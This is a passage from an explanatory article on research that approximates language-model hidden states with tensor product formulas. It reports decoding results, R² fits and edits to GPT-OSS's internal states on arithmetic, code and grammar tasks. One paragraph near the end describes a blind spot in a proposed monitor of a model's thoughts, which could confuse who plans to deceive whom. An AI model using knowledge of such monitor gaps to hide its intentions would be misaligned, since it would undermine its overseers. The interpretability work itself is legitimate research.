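| Subject-verb-object sentences | Subject, verb, object | 100% | Bag-of-words |
| Complex sentences | Bidirectional | More accurate than the real hidden states | Syntactic; bag-of-words |

For the lists, the best scheme had only 12 roles, while the preceding-word scheme had 301. The nouns in a list never repeat, so preceding-word roles contain enough information to reconstruct the list. They did worse because they matched the arrangement of the hidden states less closely.

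For complex sentences, bidirectional roles did much better than the syntactic scheme, in which a word's role is its grammatical path to the main verb, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". This surprised McCoy and colleagues because other researchers had found plenty of syntax in language models. The decoders had to output words in order, which may have favoured bidirectional roles, so the researchers trained new decoders to output the sentence's parse tree instead. Bidirectional roles still did better, and the researchers concluded that the representation of the full stop mainly encodes word order.

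That conclusion needs a small qualification because a bidirectional role also reveals the sentence's length. A small grammar allows only a limited number of structures at each length, so the role partly indicates a word's grammatical function.

### Why the decoder does better on the approximation

At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reproduced 71% of the complex sentences from the real hidden states and 96% from the formula's approximations of those states, although it was trained only on real hidden states.

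This is less paradoxical than it looks, because the formula computes its vector from the sentence itself, with every word and position given, rather than from the hidden state. The hidden state is the formula's vector plus some deviation, which can cause decoding errors.

For example, the formula in the first section gave (2, 1, 3) for the string AB and (1, 0, 3) for BA. Suppose a network's actual vector for AB is (1.4, 0.3, 3.1). A decoder that picks the string with the nearest formula vector would wrongly return BA, because the squared distance is 0.26 to BA's vector and 0.86 to AB's. Given the formula's vector (2, 1, 3) instead, the same decoder returns AB. Fitting the formula over many strings tends to average out deviations that point in different directions.

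McCoy and colleagues explain the result by proposing that the full stop's hidden state has the structure of a TPR but realises it imperfectly, that the decoder learns to rely on that structure, and that the formula supplies a clean version of it. They also use the result in the older debate about whether neural networks are symbol systems.

Their interpretation explains the improvement well. A decoder trained on real hidden states would probably not do so well on the formula's vectors if it had learned to use some unrelated property. But the 96% does not measure how much of the sentence GPT-OSS's hidden state retains, because the formula received the correct words as input. The 71% is a better guide to that, though it is a lower bound because a stronger decoder might extract more.

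The deviations also need not be noise. A model with fixed weights computes the same hidden state whenever it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so the text determines the deviation. The deviation could contain a prediction of the next word, for example. McCoy and colleagues leave this question open, but they suspect that such deviations help language models combine strict rules with statistical judgement.

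Another weakness of the experiment is that the decoders are not part of the language models. The decoders show that a newly trained network can use the structure in the full stop, but GPT-OSS itself might not use it.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The second experiment removes this weakness by letting GPT-OSS produce the output. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar:

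| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | change(y), where y is the list S, M, V and "change" puts a Q at the front | Q, S, M, V |
| Passivization | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Tense change | The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tutor. | The detective who recommends the astronauts recognizes the tutor. |
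| Question formation | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician. | Would the professor who the painter will encourage visit the musician? |

All six tasks depend on the structure of the input. The tense task, for instance, requires finding each verb's subject, because English marks singular and plural on present-tense verbs but not on most past-tense ones. In the code task, the prompt defines two functions and two lists, and the model must work out which function to apply to which list. GPT-OSS correctly answered 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passivization items, and over 96% of the items in each of the other tasks.

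Each prompt begins with instructions and at least one solved example. These are the same for every item in a task, so their hidden states never change and the researchers did not replace them. They replaced the hidden state of every token from the first one that varies between items onward, at all 25 layers (counting the initial token vectors as a layer). This included the formatting tokens after the question, since these can also hold information about it.

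GPT-OSS then wrote its answer one token at a time, as usual. It computed the answer tokens' hidden states itself, but its only information about the question came from the formula's vectors, which had replaced all of its own processing of the question. The formula has a term for each token of "7 + −6 * 3" but none for the intermediate result −18, so GPT-OSS presumably had to do much of the calculation while writing the answer.

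The researchers fitted a separate formula for each layer. Each filler vector has 100 entries and each role vector has 50, so the TPR has 5,000 numbers, which W converts to the 2,880 in GPT-OSS's representation. So although the formula is simple in form, W has 14.4 million entries per layer, or 360 million across the 25 layers.

### Roles for tokens that describe other tokens

Replacing every hidden state requires a hypothesis about what each one contains. McCoy and colleagues compared five, which differ in whether a token's hidden state describes only that token or also the ones before it, and in how they define positions. For the word "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", the hypotheses are:

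| Role scheme | Contents of the hidden state for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | The: present; spy: present; helped: present |
| Bidirectional, own token only | helped: (2, 0) |
| Bidirectional, all tokens so far | The: (0, 2); spy: (1, 1); helped: (2, 0) |
| Task-specific, own token only | helped: verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | The: subject determiner/verb; spy: subject noun/verb; helped: verb/verb |

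Task-specific roles name a token's function in the task. For sentences, these are grammatical positions such as "subject noun". In the code task, a role might be "second element of list y, the first list defined". In arithmetic, a digit's role includes whether it is negative and which operators have appeared so far, because the order of operations affects how the model must use it. The researchers wrote a short parsing procedure for each task to assign these roles.

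The last row of the table uses pair-based roles. Each one combines the position of the token being described with the position of the token whose hidden state describes it. The formula for "helped" is then

h(helped) ≈ W(f_The ⊗ r_subject determiner/verb + f_spy ⊗ r_subject noun/verb + f_helped ⊗ r_verb/verb) + b

In the hidden state for "poet", "spy" has a different role, the pair subject noun/object noun. McCoy and colleagues chose pair-based roles because one word can affect others differently. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" should matter more to the hidden state for "poet", the word it describes, than to the one for "spy". Pair-based roles also resemble attention, the Transformer mechanism that determines how much information passes from one token to another based on both tokens.

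A sentence of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 such pairs, because the first token's hidden state describes one token, the second's describes two, and so on. "The spy helped the poet" has 15, not counting the full stop and formatting tokens.

Pair-based roles did best on all six tasks. Substituting the hidden states changed GPT-OSS's average accuracy most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. Schemes in which each hidden state describes only its own token did worse, which is evidence that GPT-OSS's hidden states combine information about several tokens.

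The small gaps are strong evidence that the formula preserves what GPT-OSS needs for these tasks. They are weaker evidence for the particular roles. The formula can give "subject noun/verb" and "subject noun/object noun" unrelated vectors, so nothing forces "subject noun" to mean the same thing throughout the sentence. The scheme also usually has more roles than its closest competitor, bidirectional roles for all tokens so far:

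| Task | Bidirectional roles | Pair-based roles |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Code execution | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passivization and tense change | 993 | 1,130 |
| Question formation | 1,038 | 1,283 |

The number of roles does not fully explain how accurate an approximation is. Pair-based roles were the most accurate on syllogisms despite being fewer, and in the code task 99 task-specific roles for single tokens slightly outperformed 1,329 bidirectional ones. But on the three grammar tasks, bidirectional roles came close to the most accurate scheme. Approximation accuracy alone therefore can't establish that GPT-OSS represents those sentences by grammar and not word order, so McCoy and colleagues used edits to distinguish between the two.

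The scores also count correct answers without comparing individual answers. GPT-OSS fails on about a quarter of the syllogisms, so a similar score with the formula could include failures on different problems.

### How much of the hidden state the formula explains

Zhang and McCoy asked how close the formula's vectors are to the real ones as lists of numbers. Their measure, R², compares the formula's squared error with the error from guessing the average vector every time:

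R² = 1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the actual vector, ĥ is the formula's approximation and h̄ is the average. R² is 1 if the approximation is perfect and 0 if it always equals the average.

The experiments used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The formulas approximated the last-layer hidden state of the full stop in three language models and the output of three embedding models, which are networks trained to summarise a text in one vector for uses such as search.

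| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

The formula leaves 6–10% of the variance unexplained in the embedding models and 26–36% in the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for the language models because these models were not trained to summarise a sentence in the representation of its full stop.

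Only three words vary in these sentences, and the formula adds one term each for the subject, verb and object. It can represent any effect that a word has regardless of the others, but not an effect that depends on a combination of words, such as something specific to a doctor helping a nurse. Apart from any error in the fitting, the missing variance must come from such combinations. It makes sense for a language model to have more of them, because it uses the last hidden state to predict the next word, which often depends on who did what to whom.

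### How behaviour can survive a poor fit

Replacing a hidden state with a formula's output can leave the model's behaviour unchanged even when the formula's R² is low, because later computations may not use the part that the formula misses. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is +1 or −1, depending on which of two equally common nouns is the subject. The second varies for an unrelated reason, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The total variance is 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625. A formula that predicts the first entry exactly and always gives the average for the second has an R² of 1/1.5625 = 0.64, the same as for OLMo-2-13B. If the next layer uses only the first entry, replacing the hidden state with the formula's output doesn't change the model's behaviour.

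Conversely, if the second entry has a standard deviation of 3, a formula that predicts only that entry has an R² of 0.9 but contains no information about the noun.

A formula's vectors can successfully replace a network's own without capturing all of their variance. Zhang and McCoy trained six small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, then gave the decoders the formula's vectors in place of the real ones. The decoders were correct on 99.97% of sequences on average, with an average R² of 0.94. For one reversing network, R² was only 0.83, yet the decoder made no errors, so it did not need the roughly one-sixth of the variance that the formula missed.

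Among the embedding models, a higher R² does not always make the words easier to recover. Zhang and McCoy used the fitted formula to work backwards from a vector to the subject of its sentence. They identified the subject 100% of the time for EmbeddingGemma but only 90% for ModernBERT, which has the higher R². A classifier trained directly on ModernBERT's vectors identified it 99% of the time, so those vectors do contain the information.

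In language models, some entries of the hidden states vary so much that they dominate measures of similarity, although they matter little for behaviour. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel described these entries in 2021 and called them rogue dimensions. A formula trained to minimise squared error could fit them well and fit more important entries poorly. McCoy and colleagues therefore rescaled every entry to the same variance before fitting, and reversed the rescaling before putting the vectors into GPT-OSS.

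Neither study reports both R² and approximation accuracy for the same hidden states of a language model. The closest comparison is between their results for GPT-OSS and OLMo-2-13B on similar sentences with a simple subject-verb-object structure. McCoy and colleagues' decoders recovered every word from the formula's vectors, while Zhang and McCoy found R² values of 0.74 and 0.64. The formula therefore seems to capture almost completely which word is in which position, but a much smaller share of the other information in the hidden state at the full stop.

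### Combinations that the formula has not seen

Neither measure rules out the alternative that each pair of word and position has its own vector. To test this, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position when they fitted the formula to the embedding models. The average R² was 0.97 on familiar combinations and 0.95 on sentences with at least one withheld combination. For the recurrent networks, accuracy on sequences with a withheld pair averaged 94%, ranging from 82% for a copying GRU to 100% for the two simplest networks.

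McCoy and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models. For full stops, the formula predicted new combinations well above chance, except at the first layer of some models. For GPT-OSS, it did so on every task except arithmetic. So for most of these hidden states, the fit reflects a shared way of combining words with positions.

### Limits and later work

All the inputs come from templates or small grammars. In the GPT-OSS grammar tasks, every word is a single token and no noun, verb or adjective appears twice in a sentence. In ordinary text, a rare word may be split into several tokens, and a researcher would have to decide whether the fragments are separate fillers and what roles they have. Researchers can write the roles by hand for arithmetic with three numbers, but this is much harder for an open-ended conversation.

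McCoy and colleagues also ran the six tasks on only one language model, because the analysis took a little over 3,000 hours on Nvidia H100 and H200 processors. They assumed that a token's representation has the same contents at every layer, although they think different layers probably encode different information. The formula can still succeed if each layer encodes some subset of the assumed contents.

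As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated these fits. The closest follow-up, *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), instead trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The classifiers used the hidden state of a sentence's last token to predict whether a given person, such as the doctor in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, performed the action or received it. They were correct 97.5–98.9% of the time, which supports the finding that the hidden state at the end of a sentence records who did what.

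The classifiers failed, however, when the researchers trained them on some pairs of people and tested them on another. Accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This may look like evidence against a shared code for positions, but a TPR also gives little reason to expect success. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the TPR by

(f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

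up to its sign. For a driver and a passenger, the second factor is the same but the first is different, so a classifier that has learned one direction need not work for the other. The rival account predicts the same difficulty. Neither account explains why accuracy fell below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the design of the test.

Information about who acts on whom was almost absent from a small part of the hidden state that other researchers had proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts. They had proposed this part because its contents can be translated into words. Classifiers scored 57–59% on it, slightly below their score on a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only those words could have trouble distinguishing "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", even though the full hidden state contains that information.

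## How does editing the symbols change what a model does?

Replacing a network's whole hidden state with the formula's vector tests all the formula's terms together. If the network still works, that doesn't show that it responds to each term separately. This distinction was central to Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of neural networks, which, as Soulos and colleagues recount, required each part of a mental representation to have its own causal effects.

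Constituent surgery tests whether editing the symbols changes a model's output. A researcher takes a hidden state from the network, subtracts the symbolic approximation's vector for one filler-role pair and adds its vector for another. If the network uses these parts as the approximation predicts, its output should change as though the corresponding part of the input had changed.

### The algebra of an edit

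In the worked example from the first section, the letters have the vectors f_A = (1, 0) and f_B = (0, 1), the positions have r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1), and the string AB has the matrix [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. Now add a letter C with f_C = (1, 1). Turning AB into CB means subtracting "A in first" and adding "C in first", which comes to

(f_C − f_A) ⊗ r₁ = (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

The edited matrix is [[1, 0], [2, 1]]. Unbinding it with the same vectors as before, u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1), gives

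first position: (1×1 + 0×(−1), 2×1 + 1×(−1)) = (1, 1) = f_C

second position: (1×0 + 0×1, 2×0 + 1×1) = (0, 1) = f_B

The first letter is now C and the second is still B, although the two letters share entries of the matrix.

Replacing a symbol requires subtracting the old one as well as adding the new one. If a researcher tries to turn AB into BB by adding "B in first" without subtracting "A in first", the first position holds f_A + f_B = (1, 1), which is the vector for C, so the result is CB.

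For a hidden state h, the general equation for replacing one filler with another is

h′ = h + W((f_new − f_old) ⊗ r)

The constant vector b cancels because it is the same before and after the edit. With the W from the first section, changing A to C adds (0, 0, −1) to the hidden state for AB, which takes it from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 2). Only one entry changes here, but in the trained networks an edit changes every entry by a precise amount. The method does not assume that each word has its own entries.

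Moving a filler to a new role uses the same idea with the roles exchanged:

h′ = h + W(f ⊗ (r_new − r_old))

If another filler already occupies the new role, it has to move as well. Swapping the letters of AB therefore takes two moves, which add up to (f_B − f_A) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂) = [[0, 1], [0, −1]]. Applying W to this gives (−1, −1, 0). Adding that to the hidden state for AB, (2, 1, 3), gives (1, 0, 3), the value for BA in the earlier table.

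These edits depend on differences between terms, which the data can determine better than the individual terms. In a set of five-letter lists, for example, every list has a letter in first position. The formula would fit just as well if a constant vector were subtracted from b and added to every first-position term, so the size of "A in first" is partly arbitrary. The constant cancels when an edit replaces one letter in first position with another.

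Surgery also leaves in place whatever the formula fails to explain, because it changes only the formula's part of the hidden state. If a network's actual vector for AB is (1.4, 0.3, 3.1), changing A to C produces (1.4, 0.3, 2.1), which differs from the formula's vector for CB by the same amount as the original differed from its vector for AB. Keeping this difference helps if it contains other information the network needs, which replacing the whole vector would erase, but hurts if it depends on the old word. For example, anything specific to a spy helping a poet will remain in the hidden state after "astronaut" replaces "spy".

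One fitted formula provides thousands of edits. In the subject-verb-object sentences from the previous section, any of 80 nouns can be replaced with any of the other 79 in either of two positions, which gives 80 × 79 × 2 = 12,640 replacements. The researcher can calculate any of these from the formula, whereas activation patching would require running the model on the new sentence.

### The first edits, on movement commands

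Soulos and colleagues first tried editing the vectors of the GRU that translates SCAN commands into actions. In the simplest example, from a talk they gave, they take the GRU's vector for "jump twice", subtract the vector for "jump" in its role, and add the vector for "run" in the same role. The decoder's output should change from "jump, jump" to "run, run".

Other replacements change the output much more. Replacing "opposite" with "around" in "jump opposite left" should make the decoder output "turn left, jump" four times, which is eight actions instead of three. Swapping one action for another in the old output would not produce this sequence, and the decoder receives only the edited vector, not the new command.

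The researchers took the roles for these edits from the 47 rules they had worked out by hand. They replaced a word only with another of the same grammatical category, meaning that each could appear wherever the other could. They never replaced "and" or "after", because these words affect the roles of many others in the command. When a replacement changed another word's role under the rules, they also moved that word to its new role.

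They also applied several edits in a row to the same vector. One series starts from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", where "after" means that the second half comes first:

| Edit | Output for the second half | Output for the first half |
|---|---|---|
| None | (turn right, turn right, jump) × 3 | (turn left, run) × 2 |
| run → look | (turn right, turn right, jump) × 3 | (turn left, look) × 2 |
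| jump → walk | (turn right, turn right, walk) × 3 | (turn left, look) × 2 |
| left → right | (turn right, turn right, walk) × 3 | (turn right, look) × 2 |
| twice → thrice | (turn right, turn right, walk) × 3 | (turn right, look) × 3 |
| opposite → around | (turn right, walk) × 12 | (turn right, look) × 3 |

The GRU's decoder gave the correct output at every step. By the end, five of the eight words had changed and the output had grown from 13 actions to 30.

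Soulos and colleagues made random series of edits and measured the share of series in which the output was correct after every edit. This share was 98.5% with no edits, which is the GRU's accuracy, and stayed above 83% however many edits they made. The measure is demanding because a score of 83% on series of five edits requires each edit to succeed about 97% of the time on average.

Soulos and colleagues describe surgery as a more general version of the word-vector analogies between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Surgery also uses each word's role. In the command "jump left after jump twice", subtracting a plain vector for "jump" would not specify which "jump" to change. The two have different roles, so surgery can change either one to "walk" without changing the other.

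### Letters and full stops

In 2026 McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on their letter networks, with 1,000 edits and the bidirectional roles that had fitted best. For example, a reversing network that reads W X C should output C X W. If the researcher replaces the C in third position with D, the network should output D X W. Success rates were near-perfect for perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck Transformers on all three tasks. They left out ordinary Transformers because the formula for those has only one pair per vector, so an edit would have overwritten the whole vector.

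Replacing a letter is easy under bidirectional roles because the other letters keep their roles. Lengthening the list would be much harder, because adding a letter at the end changes the role of every existing letter, and so every existing term. For example, Q has the role (0, 2) in Q M Z but (0, 3) in Q M Z C. Under left-to-right roles, the same edit would only add one term. The number of terms an edit affects therefore depends on the role scheme as well as the edit itself.

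For the seven language models' hidden states at full stops, McCoy and colleagues used two fixed templates. One was a list of five nouns, in which they replaced a random word. The other was a sentence with two clauses, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the teacher", in which they replaced a random subject or object. They trained new decoders and fitted new formulas for these templates, with six roles for the sentences (the subject, verb and object of each clause). In all cases, the decoders reproduced the edited text almost as accurately as the original text from unedited hidden states.

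This result is stronger than successfully replacing whole vectors, because most of each edited vector still comes from the language model. A decoder that produces "astronaut" after such an edit also has to decode the other words from the original hidden state. But these edits don't change what the language model itself writes.

### Why one word takes many edits in GPT-OSS

To change a language model's own output, McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS while it performed the six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They used the pair-based roles, so each word has a term in its own hidden state and in those of all later tokens. Turning "The spy helped the poet." into "The astronaut helped the poet." requires these edits:

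| Hidden state for | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| The | nothing | nothing |
| spy | spy: subject noun/subject noun | astronaut: subject noun/subject noun |
| helped | spy: subject noun/verb | astronaut: subject noun/verb |
| the | spy: subject noun/object determiner | astronaut: subject noun/object determiner |
| poet | spy: subject noun/object noun | astronaut: subject noun/object noun |
| full stop | spy: subject noun/full stop | astronaut: subject noun/full stop |

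The first "The" needs no edit because GPT-OSS processes it before it reaches "spy". In every other row the fillers are the same but the role is different. At layer ℓ, the vector to add to the hidden state of token j is

W_ℓ((f_astronaut − f_spy) ⊗ r_subject noun/j)

where the filler and role vectors also belong to layer ℓ, because each layer has its own formula. Five tokens at 25 layers make 125 hidden states to edit, and the formatting tokens after the sentence add more.

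The edits have to cover later tokens because GPT-OSS can attend to all of them while it generates its answer. If a researcher changed only the hidden states for "spy", those for "helped" and "poet" would still encode a sentence with a spy as its subject. Editing only the word's own hidden states works almost as well as editing the later ones too when the word changes, but much less well when its position changes.

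The edits have to cover many layers to test the formula for each one. If a researcher changed only the initial vector for "spy" to the one for "astronaut", GPT-OSS would recompute all the later hidden states from it, just as if the researcher had typed a different word, and the formulas for the later layers would go untested. Each edit must also start from the hidden state that GPT-OSS computed for the original sentence. Otherwise a layer that had already received "astronaut" from the layer below would get the same change twice.

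### Changing what fills a position

McCoy and colleagues ran 100 edits of each type on GPT-OSS, fewer than on the smaller networks because each edit takes more computation. One type changed a digit in an arithmetic problem. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. After an edit that replaces 3 with 8, it should answer −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type succeeded at a rate of 0.978.

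Surgery cannot update a product that GPT-OSS has already calculated, because the formula has no terms for intermediate results. If the hidden states near the end of the problem contained the product, −12, and GPT-OSS relied on it, the edit would often fail. The high success rate suggests that GPT-OSS either doesn't store the product there or gives it little weight once the digits have changed.

For the programming task, suppose that the function "change" puts a Q at the front of a list, the function "alter" reverses it, the list x is U, C and the list y is S, M, V. The correct output for change(y) is then Q, S, M, V. Four types of edit had these success rates:

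- **Changing a letter in a list** succeeded at a rate of 0.99. Replacing M with K in y should give Q, S, K, V.
- **Changing a number of repetitions** had a rate of 1.00. It applies to functions that repeat a list, and replacing 2 with 3 in the definition should add a whole extra copy to the output.
- **Changing which function the code calls** had a rate of 0.95. With "alter" in place of "change", the output should be V, M, S.
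- **Changing the list that the function receives** had a rate of 0.96. With x in place of y, the output should be Q, U, C.

The last two are the most informative, because the edited word never appears in the answer. Replacing "change" with "alter" can only work if GPT-OSS finds and applies the other function's definition. So the edited symbol must affect which calculation GPT-OSS carries out, as well as which words it copies.

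### Moving a symbol to a new position

A role edit keeps the same words and changes how they are arranged. For example, swapping the 5 and the 3 in 5 + 3 × 4 should change the answer from 17 to 23. Such swaps succeeded 97.8% of the time, as often as replacing a digit did. A code that recorded only which numbers are present could not support these swaps, because the numbers stay the same.

Moving a word within a sentence is more complicated. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists." into "The polite economists stopped the tourists.", the researcher has to change the role of "polite" from object adjective to subject adjective. Under the pair-based scheme, the terms for "polite" are:

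| Hidden state for | Original sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The | none | none |
| economists | none | subject adjective/subject noun |
| stopped | none | subject adjective/verb |
| the | none | subject adjective/object determiner |
| polite | object adjective/object adjective | subject adjective/subject adjective |
| tourists | object adjective/object noun | subject adjective/object noun |
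| full stop | object adjective/full stop | subject adjective/full stop |

GPT-OSS computed the hidden states for "economists", "stopped" and "the" before it reached "polite", so they contain no term for "polite" to subtract. If the adjective comes first, the formula predicts that each of these hidden states will gain a term for "polite", and that the hidden state for "polite" will lose its terms for those three words, which now come later in the sentence.

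This edit is smaller with grammatical roles than with bidirectional roles. "Economists" is the subject noun in both sentences, so its grammatical role stays the same. With bidirectional roles, moving "polite" forward would also shift the positions of "economists", "stopped" and "the".

McCoy and colleagues moved three kinds of modifier from the object to the subject in the tense task. The edits had a success rate of 0.980 for adjectives, 0.892 for prepositional phrases and 0.958 for relative clauses. Phrases and clauses need more edits than adjectives because each of their words has its own terms.

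Relative clauses are a particularly good test because moving one can change the form of a verb. "The economists stopped the tourist who helped the doctor" should become "The economists stop the tourist who helps the doctor". If the clause moves to the subject, the answer should be "The economists who help the doctor stop the tourist". "Helps" changes to "help" because the clause now describes several economists instead of one tourist. The past-tense input has "helped" in both cases, so GPT-OSS has to compute the ending from the clause's new position.

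In the programming task, the researchers also moved a letter from one list to the other, with a success rate of 0.950. This changes which variable the letter belongs to, so a function call on the second list should now include it.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the positional information that their role edits change must have emerged in training, because GPT-OSS has no built-in position vector for the edits to adjust. The original Transformer of 2017 added such a vector to each token's initial vector. GPT-OSS instead uses rotary position embedding, which takes position into account only when attention compares tokens and adds no position vector to the hidden states. A further experiment indicates that the edits to sentences depend on grammatical structure, and not only on word order.

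### The average over all types of edit

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with an average success rate of 0.903. The ten rates above are mostly higher than that:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number of repetitions | 1.00 |
| Change a letter in a list | 0.99 |
| Move an adjective | 0.980 |
| Change a digit | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Change a function's argument | 0.96 |
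| Move a relative clause | 0.958 |
| Change which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter to another list | 0.950 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |

The exact order of the rows in this table means little. With 100 edits per type, a rate of 0.95 has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a repeat of the test could easily swap most neighbouring rows.

The ten types listed in the paper have an average success rate of 0.964, compared with 0.903 overall. If each counts as one of the 31 types, the other 21 must average about 0.87 and account for almost nine-tenths of all the failures. Some of those 21 could be much less reliable than their average. McCoy and colleagues describe the ten as a selection and list the individual rates in an online supplement. A reader who saw only the selection would think the edits were more reliable than they are.

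McCoy and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.903 and 1 as a sign that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic, since a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit. The gap could also come from error in the fitted formula, which can point an edit in slightly the wrong direction even if the network's own encoding is exact. Or the deviations that surgery leaves behind could preserve traces of the old input.

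GPT-OSS's ordinary mistakes may also contribute to the gap, since it answers only 76% of unedited syllogisms correctly. If an edit counts as successful only when GPT-OSS answers the new syllogism correctly, even perfect edits would succeed about 76% of the time, unless the researchers tested only syllogisms it can solve. If syllogism edits also made up five of the 31 types, about an even share for one of six tasks, these mistakes alone would explain about 40% of the gap.

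## How precise are the edits?

An edit to a hidden state can be precise in three senses: it makes the intended change, it preserves the rest of the answer, and it preserves the model's other behaviour. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The spy helped the poet" into the passive, and an edit replaces "spy" with "astronaut". The answer should now end in "astronaut" but still begin with "The poet was helped by the". GPT-OSS should also still answer "two" if asked how many people the sentence mentions.

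The success rates in the previous section count an edit as successful only if it makes the intended change and leaves the rest of the answer intact. McCoy and colleagues set the complete answer to the edited problem as the target, so an edit fails if "astronaut" does not appear or if "poet" turns into "baker". The test is strict, but a combined rate does not show which kind of failure is more common. In arithmetic, the answer is a single number, so there is nothing else to preserve.

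In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues fitted separate formulas for each task and tested each edit only on that task, so they did not measure effects on other behaviour. The edits don't change the network's weights, so they can't affect its answers to other prompts, but they could disturb anything else the model does with the prompt they are applied to. For example, an edit that produces the right passive sentence might still lead to a wrong answer to a follow-up question about the same sentence.

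### Editing one token or all of them

The edits to GPT-OSS change the hidden states of other tokens as well as those of the target word. To test whether the other tokens matter, McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits on the target word's hidden states alone. These local edits worked almost as well as the complete ones when they replaced a filler, but their success rate dropped substantially when they changed a role. McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own hidden states and spreads information about structure over many tokens.

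The number of hidden states left unedited does not explain the difference. In the previous section's examples, a complete edit changes five tokens to replace "spy" and six to move "polite" from the tourists to the economists. A local edit changes one token in each case, so it leaves four unedited in the first example and five in the second.

A better explanation is that writing "astronaut" only requires GPT-OSS to retrieve one word, which attention can take from the edited token, whereas writing "the polite economists" requires it to connect two words. After a local edit, the hidden state for "polite" describes an adjective of the subject, but the one for "economists" contains no adjective and the one for "tourists" still contains "polite". The hidden states therefore conflict about who is polite. The token "polite" also still comes directly before "tourists", and attention takes token order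 into account. Editing the hidden states can't change that order, but a complete edit at least removes the conflict.

The strength of this evidence about where GPT-OSS stores identity depends on whether the model recomputes the hidden states of the unedited tokens after the edit. If it doesn't, the success of local edits means that the traces of "spy" in "helped" and "poet" have little influence. If it does, those tokens can pick up "astronaut" through attention, and the old traces may disappear. Recomputing would help less with "polite", because "economists" comes before "polite" and can't receive information from it.

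Recomputing can be enough to replace a word. Zhang and McCoy returned to their prompts about an actor and a linguist, but calculated the change to each hidden state from their fitted formula instead of copying the hidden state from another run. The effects were almost the same as those of copying, so in the early layers editing the subject's token alone was enough to change the answer. However, the score covers only the word that completes the prompt, so it measures the intended change but not the other two kinds of precision.

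### Sentence structure or word order?

An edit that moves an adjective from the object to the subject also moves it earlier in the sentence. GPT-OSS might respond only to the change in position. This is a serious possibility because bidirectional roles, which record only word order, fitted the hidden states for the grammar tasks almost as well as grammatical roles did.

McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same change to the word order but different changes to the grammar. In one pair, both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

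| | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject version | The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian. |
| Object version | The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian. |

In the subject version, "popular" moves from a phrase describing the subject to the direct object. In the object version, it moves from the direct object to a phrase describing the object. The formula has different role vectors for these positions, so it gives a different edit vector for each version.

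The researchers then applied each edit vector to both sentences. If GPT-OSS responded only to word order, both vectors would work on both sentences. If it responded only to grammar, each vector would work only on its own sentence.

The test used the passivization and tense tasks. Half of the pairs used prepositional phrases, as above, and the rest used relative clauses, as in "The miner who the careful professor stops advises the ambassador" and "The miner stops the careful professor who advises the ambassador". The adjective moved later in some pairs and earlier in others. In the table, "matched" means the edit vector belongs to the sentence, and "mismatched" means it belongs to the other version.

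| Task and modifier | Adjective moves | Subject version, matched | Subject version, mismatched | Object version, matched | Object version, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase | later | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Passive, prepositional phrase | earlier | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Passive, relative clause | later | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Passive, relative clause | earlier | 1.00 | **0.53** | 1.00 | 0.07 |
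| Tense, prepositional phrase | later | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tense, prepositional phrase | earlier | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Tense, relative clause | later | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.00 | **0.38** |
| Tense, relative clause | earlier | 0.98 | **0.39** | 1.00 | **0.61** |

For prepositional phrases, matched edits nearly always worked and mismatched edits succeeded less than 2% of the time on average, a difference that word order alone can't explain.

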